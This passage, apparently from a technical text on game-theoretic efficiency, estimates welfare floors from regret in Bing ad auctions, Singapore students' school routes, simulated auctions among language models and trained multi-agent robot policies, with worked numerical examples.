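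Hoy and colleagues extend the argument to the Bing auctions, which have several positions instead of one item. For each of eleven search phrases, they took a week of auctions and simulated every alternative bid in one-cent steps. The floor was between 78 and 83 percent of the optimum for nine phrases, and 51 and 32 percent for the other two. They report an average of approximately 80 percent, but the plain mean of their eleven figures is 73 percent. Worst-case theory offers no floor for these auctions because Bing's scores differ from the advertisers' click quality. Even if the two were the same, the theory would guarantee only about 34 percent.

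Skipping the value estimates also reduces the data needed. Halving the error in this floor takes about four times as many auctions, whereas halving the error in the values and regrets that Nekipelov and colleagues estimate may take about eight times as many.

Subtracting the bidders' total regret from this floor, as in the smoothness proof, gives a bound that doesn't assume an equilibrium. In the example with two bidders, the optimum averages 1.33 and the floor is 0.94. If the bidders' average regrets, measured against the best bid for each value, add up to 0.1, the floor falls to 0.84. However, the operator again needs an upper estimate of regret, which requires some knowledge of private values.

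The advertisers in both studies had much less information than the researchers. They had to bid without knowing what their rivals were currently bidding. The researchers needed everyone's bids and scores to calculate what an advertiser would have earned with different bids.

### Students' journeys in Singapore

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) studied the morning journeys of 15,875 students to 89 schools in Singapore. For up to four days, each student carried a sensor that logged its location every 13 seconds. The students may not have known the traffic conditions or which route was fastest that day.

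The researchers had no travel times for unused routes, so they compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, attended the same school, left within the same 20 minutes and used the same type of transport, public or private. A student's "imitation regret" is how much longer their journey took than the fastest one in their group.

Among students who were not the fastest, the median imitation regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, for an average journey of about 29 minutes. About 5 percent had a regret above 22 minutes. Most students had settled into a habit, and about 94 percent of those who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route.

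Imitation regret can be too low because it leaves out faster routes that nobody in the group took, or too high because it treats a classmate's luck with the traffic as a better choice. It also depends on which alternatives count. In more than 1,400 groups with both car and public transport users, those on public transport took on average about eight and a half minutes longer than the fastest student in a car, but a family without a car could not have saved that time by choosing differently.

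Monnot and colleagues judge the network's efficiency by comparing recorded travel times with Google's route planner estimates for light traffic, rather than by using regret. No central planner could achieve shorter times than these estimates, so the ratio of recorded to estimated time is an upper limit on the price of anarchy, defined as actual time divided by optimal time. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for private transport. The overall figure means that the optimum would take at least 75 percent of the actual time. The worst-case ratio for a standard model of road delays is about 2.15.

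A bound based on regret would probably have been weaker. Suppose that delays grew linearly with traffic and that every traveller had a regret of 6 minutes on a 29-minute journey. The smoothness argument for large numbers of drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, shows only that the optimal average is at least 0.75 × 29 − 6 = 15.75 minutes, so the actual average could be up to 1.84 times the optimum. If an engineer can find a good lower bound on the optimum directly, regret may not be needed.

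*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), an earlier version of the study, puts the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. Other researchers inferred drivers' costs from traffic speeds in eastern Massachusetts and estimated a ratio of about 1.5. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), which uses data from the same Singapore experiment, cautions that students may not represent the whole population.

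### Simulated auctions between language models

Trivedi and colleagues calculated a data-based floor for auctions in which AI agents bid to answer prompts. They used the scored answers of 110 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. They defined a model's value for a prompt as its estimated accuracy on similar prompts minus a cost that grew with the model's size, so they did not have to infer values from bids.

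With all 110 models in the market, the floor, based on how closely the strongest models competed, was 79.9 percent of the optimum. Simulated bidders near equilibrium achieved 99.2 percent. Using one model for every prompt would have achieved at most 78.1 percent, and choosing the best model for each type of prompt would have achieved 89.4 percent.

The researchers also looked for bad outcomes by picking, for each simulated bidder, the response that lowered welfare most while keeping at least 95 percent of the best available profit. Welfare was still 98.8 percent of the optimum. But the same search found a loss of 5.1 percent in a market of one strong general model and three weaker, specialized ones, and a loss of only 0.8 percent in a similar market with two strong models and two weak ones.

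In smaller markets that the researchers drew at random, a higher floor also went with better outcomes in the worst cases. The worst 0.1 percent of markets reached at most 82 percent of the optimum where the floor was 63 to 64 percent, and at most 96 percent where it was at least 90 percent. A platform can raise the floor by entering a model of its own that always bids its full value. This model needs a high value only on average, whereas the strong rivals in the earlier bound need one on every prompt.

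The search covered only simple rules, in which each bidder divided its possible values into five ranges and bid a fixed fraction of its value within each range. A more flexible rule might have earned more, so a bidder's true regret could be higher than the 5 percent that the search allowed. Engineers who test trained policies can also underestimate regret if their search leaves out better policies.

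### Checking every alternative of a trained policy

The commuters were people, and the advertisers were people or bidding programs. None of these systems consisted of neural networks trained on a designer's rewards, so their regret can't be used to predict a robot team's. Only the method carries over, and it is in one respect easier to apply to a robot team, because the designer knows the rewards.

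Suppose three vehicles with frozen policies play a one-shot covering game with marginal-contribution rewards that count the whole team. Area A is worth 6, B is worth 5, C is worth 4 and D is worth 3. Vehicle 1 goes to A, and vehicles 2 and 3 both go to C, for a welfare of 10. Each vehicle has one alternative:

| Vehicle | Current area and reward | Alternative and reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
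| 1 | A, 6 | B, 5 | 0 |
| 2 | C, 0 | A, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C, 0 | D, 3 | 3 |

The regrets add up to 3, so the optimum is at most 2 × 10 + 3 = 23, and the team achieves at least 10/23, or 43 percent, of it. This lower bound is certain because the table covers every deviation. The optimum is 15, with the vehicles on B, A and C, so the team actually achieves 67 percent.

If the policies choose at random, an engineer has to estimate average rewards from simulated play, so the floor holds only with a certain confidence. With ten agents, 20 actions each and rewards between 0 and 1, standard statistical bounds put every agent's estimated regret within about 0.04 of its true regret after 10,000 simulated plays, with 95 percent confidence. The engineer should therefore add about 0.4 to the total regret before calculating the floor.

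### Training a challenger

When an agent has too many alternatives to check, engineers can estimate its regret by training a new policy for it. They freeze the other agents' policies, train the new policy on the same reward, and compare its earnings with the original's. If the new policy earns 2 more on average, the agent could have gained at least 2 by switching. If it earns no more, training may have missed a better policy. The measured gain is therefore a lower estimate of regret, and a welfare floor calculated from it is useful evidence but isn't guaranteed to hold.

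The error can be large. Suppose vehicle 3 now chooses among 4,096 routes, one for each sequence of 12 left or right turns. One route leads to D, which is now worth 30, and all the others lead to C. A challenger that tries 1,000 different routes at random has a 76 percent chance of missing D. The rewards can't guide its search, because every other route earns 0. If it misses D, the estimated regret is 0 for all three vehicles, and the floor appears to be 10/20, or 50 percent. But the optimum is 41, with the vehicles on B, A and D, so the team achieves 10/41, or 24 percent.

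A limit on the reward would give a valid floor in this example. If the designer knows that no area is worth more than 30, vehicle 3's regret is at most 30. The optimum is then at most 2 × 10 + 30 = 50, and the floor is 20 percent. Such limits are often too loose to be useful, particularly in large teams, where they add up across agents.

Engineers can also test the challenger by adding valuable areas in known places and counting how many it finds. Missing them would show that the search is too weak. A low regret estimate would be more credible if the challenger found them, although the real opportunities may be harder to find than the planted ones.

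With k blind or isolated agents, the 2 in the inequality for W* becomes 2 + k, no matter how good the challenger is. For policies that act over time, the challenger must maximize reward over the whole task, and the game must also meet the smoothness condition for long-run values.
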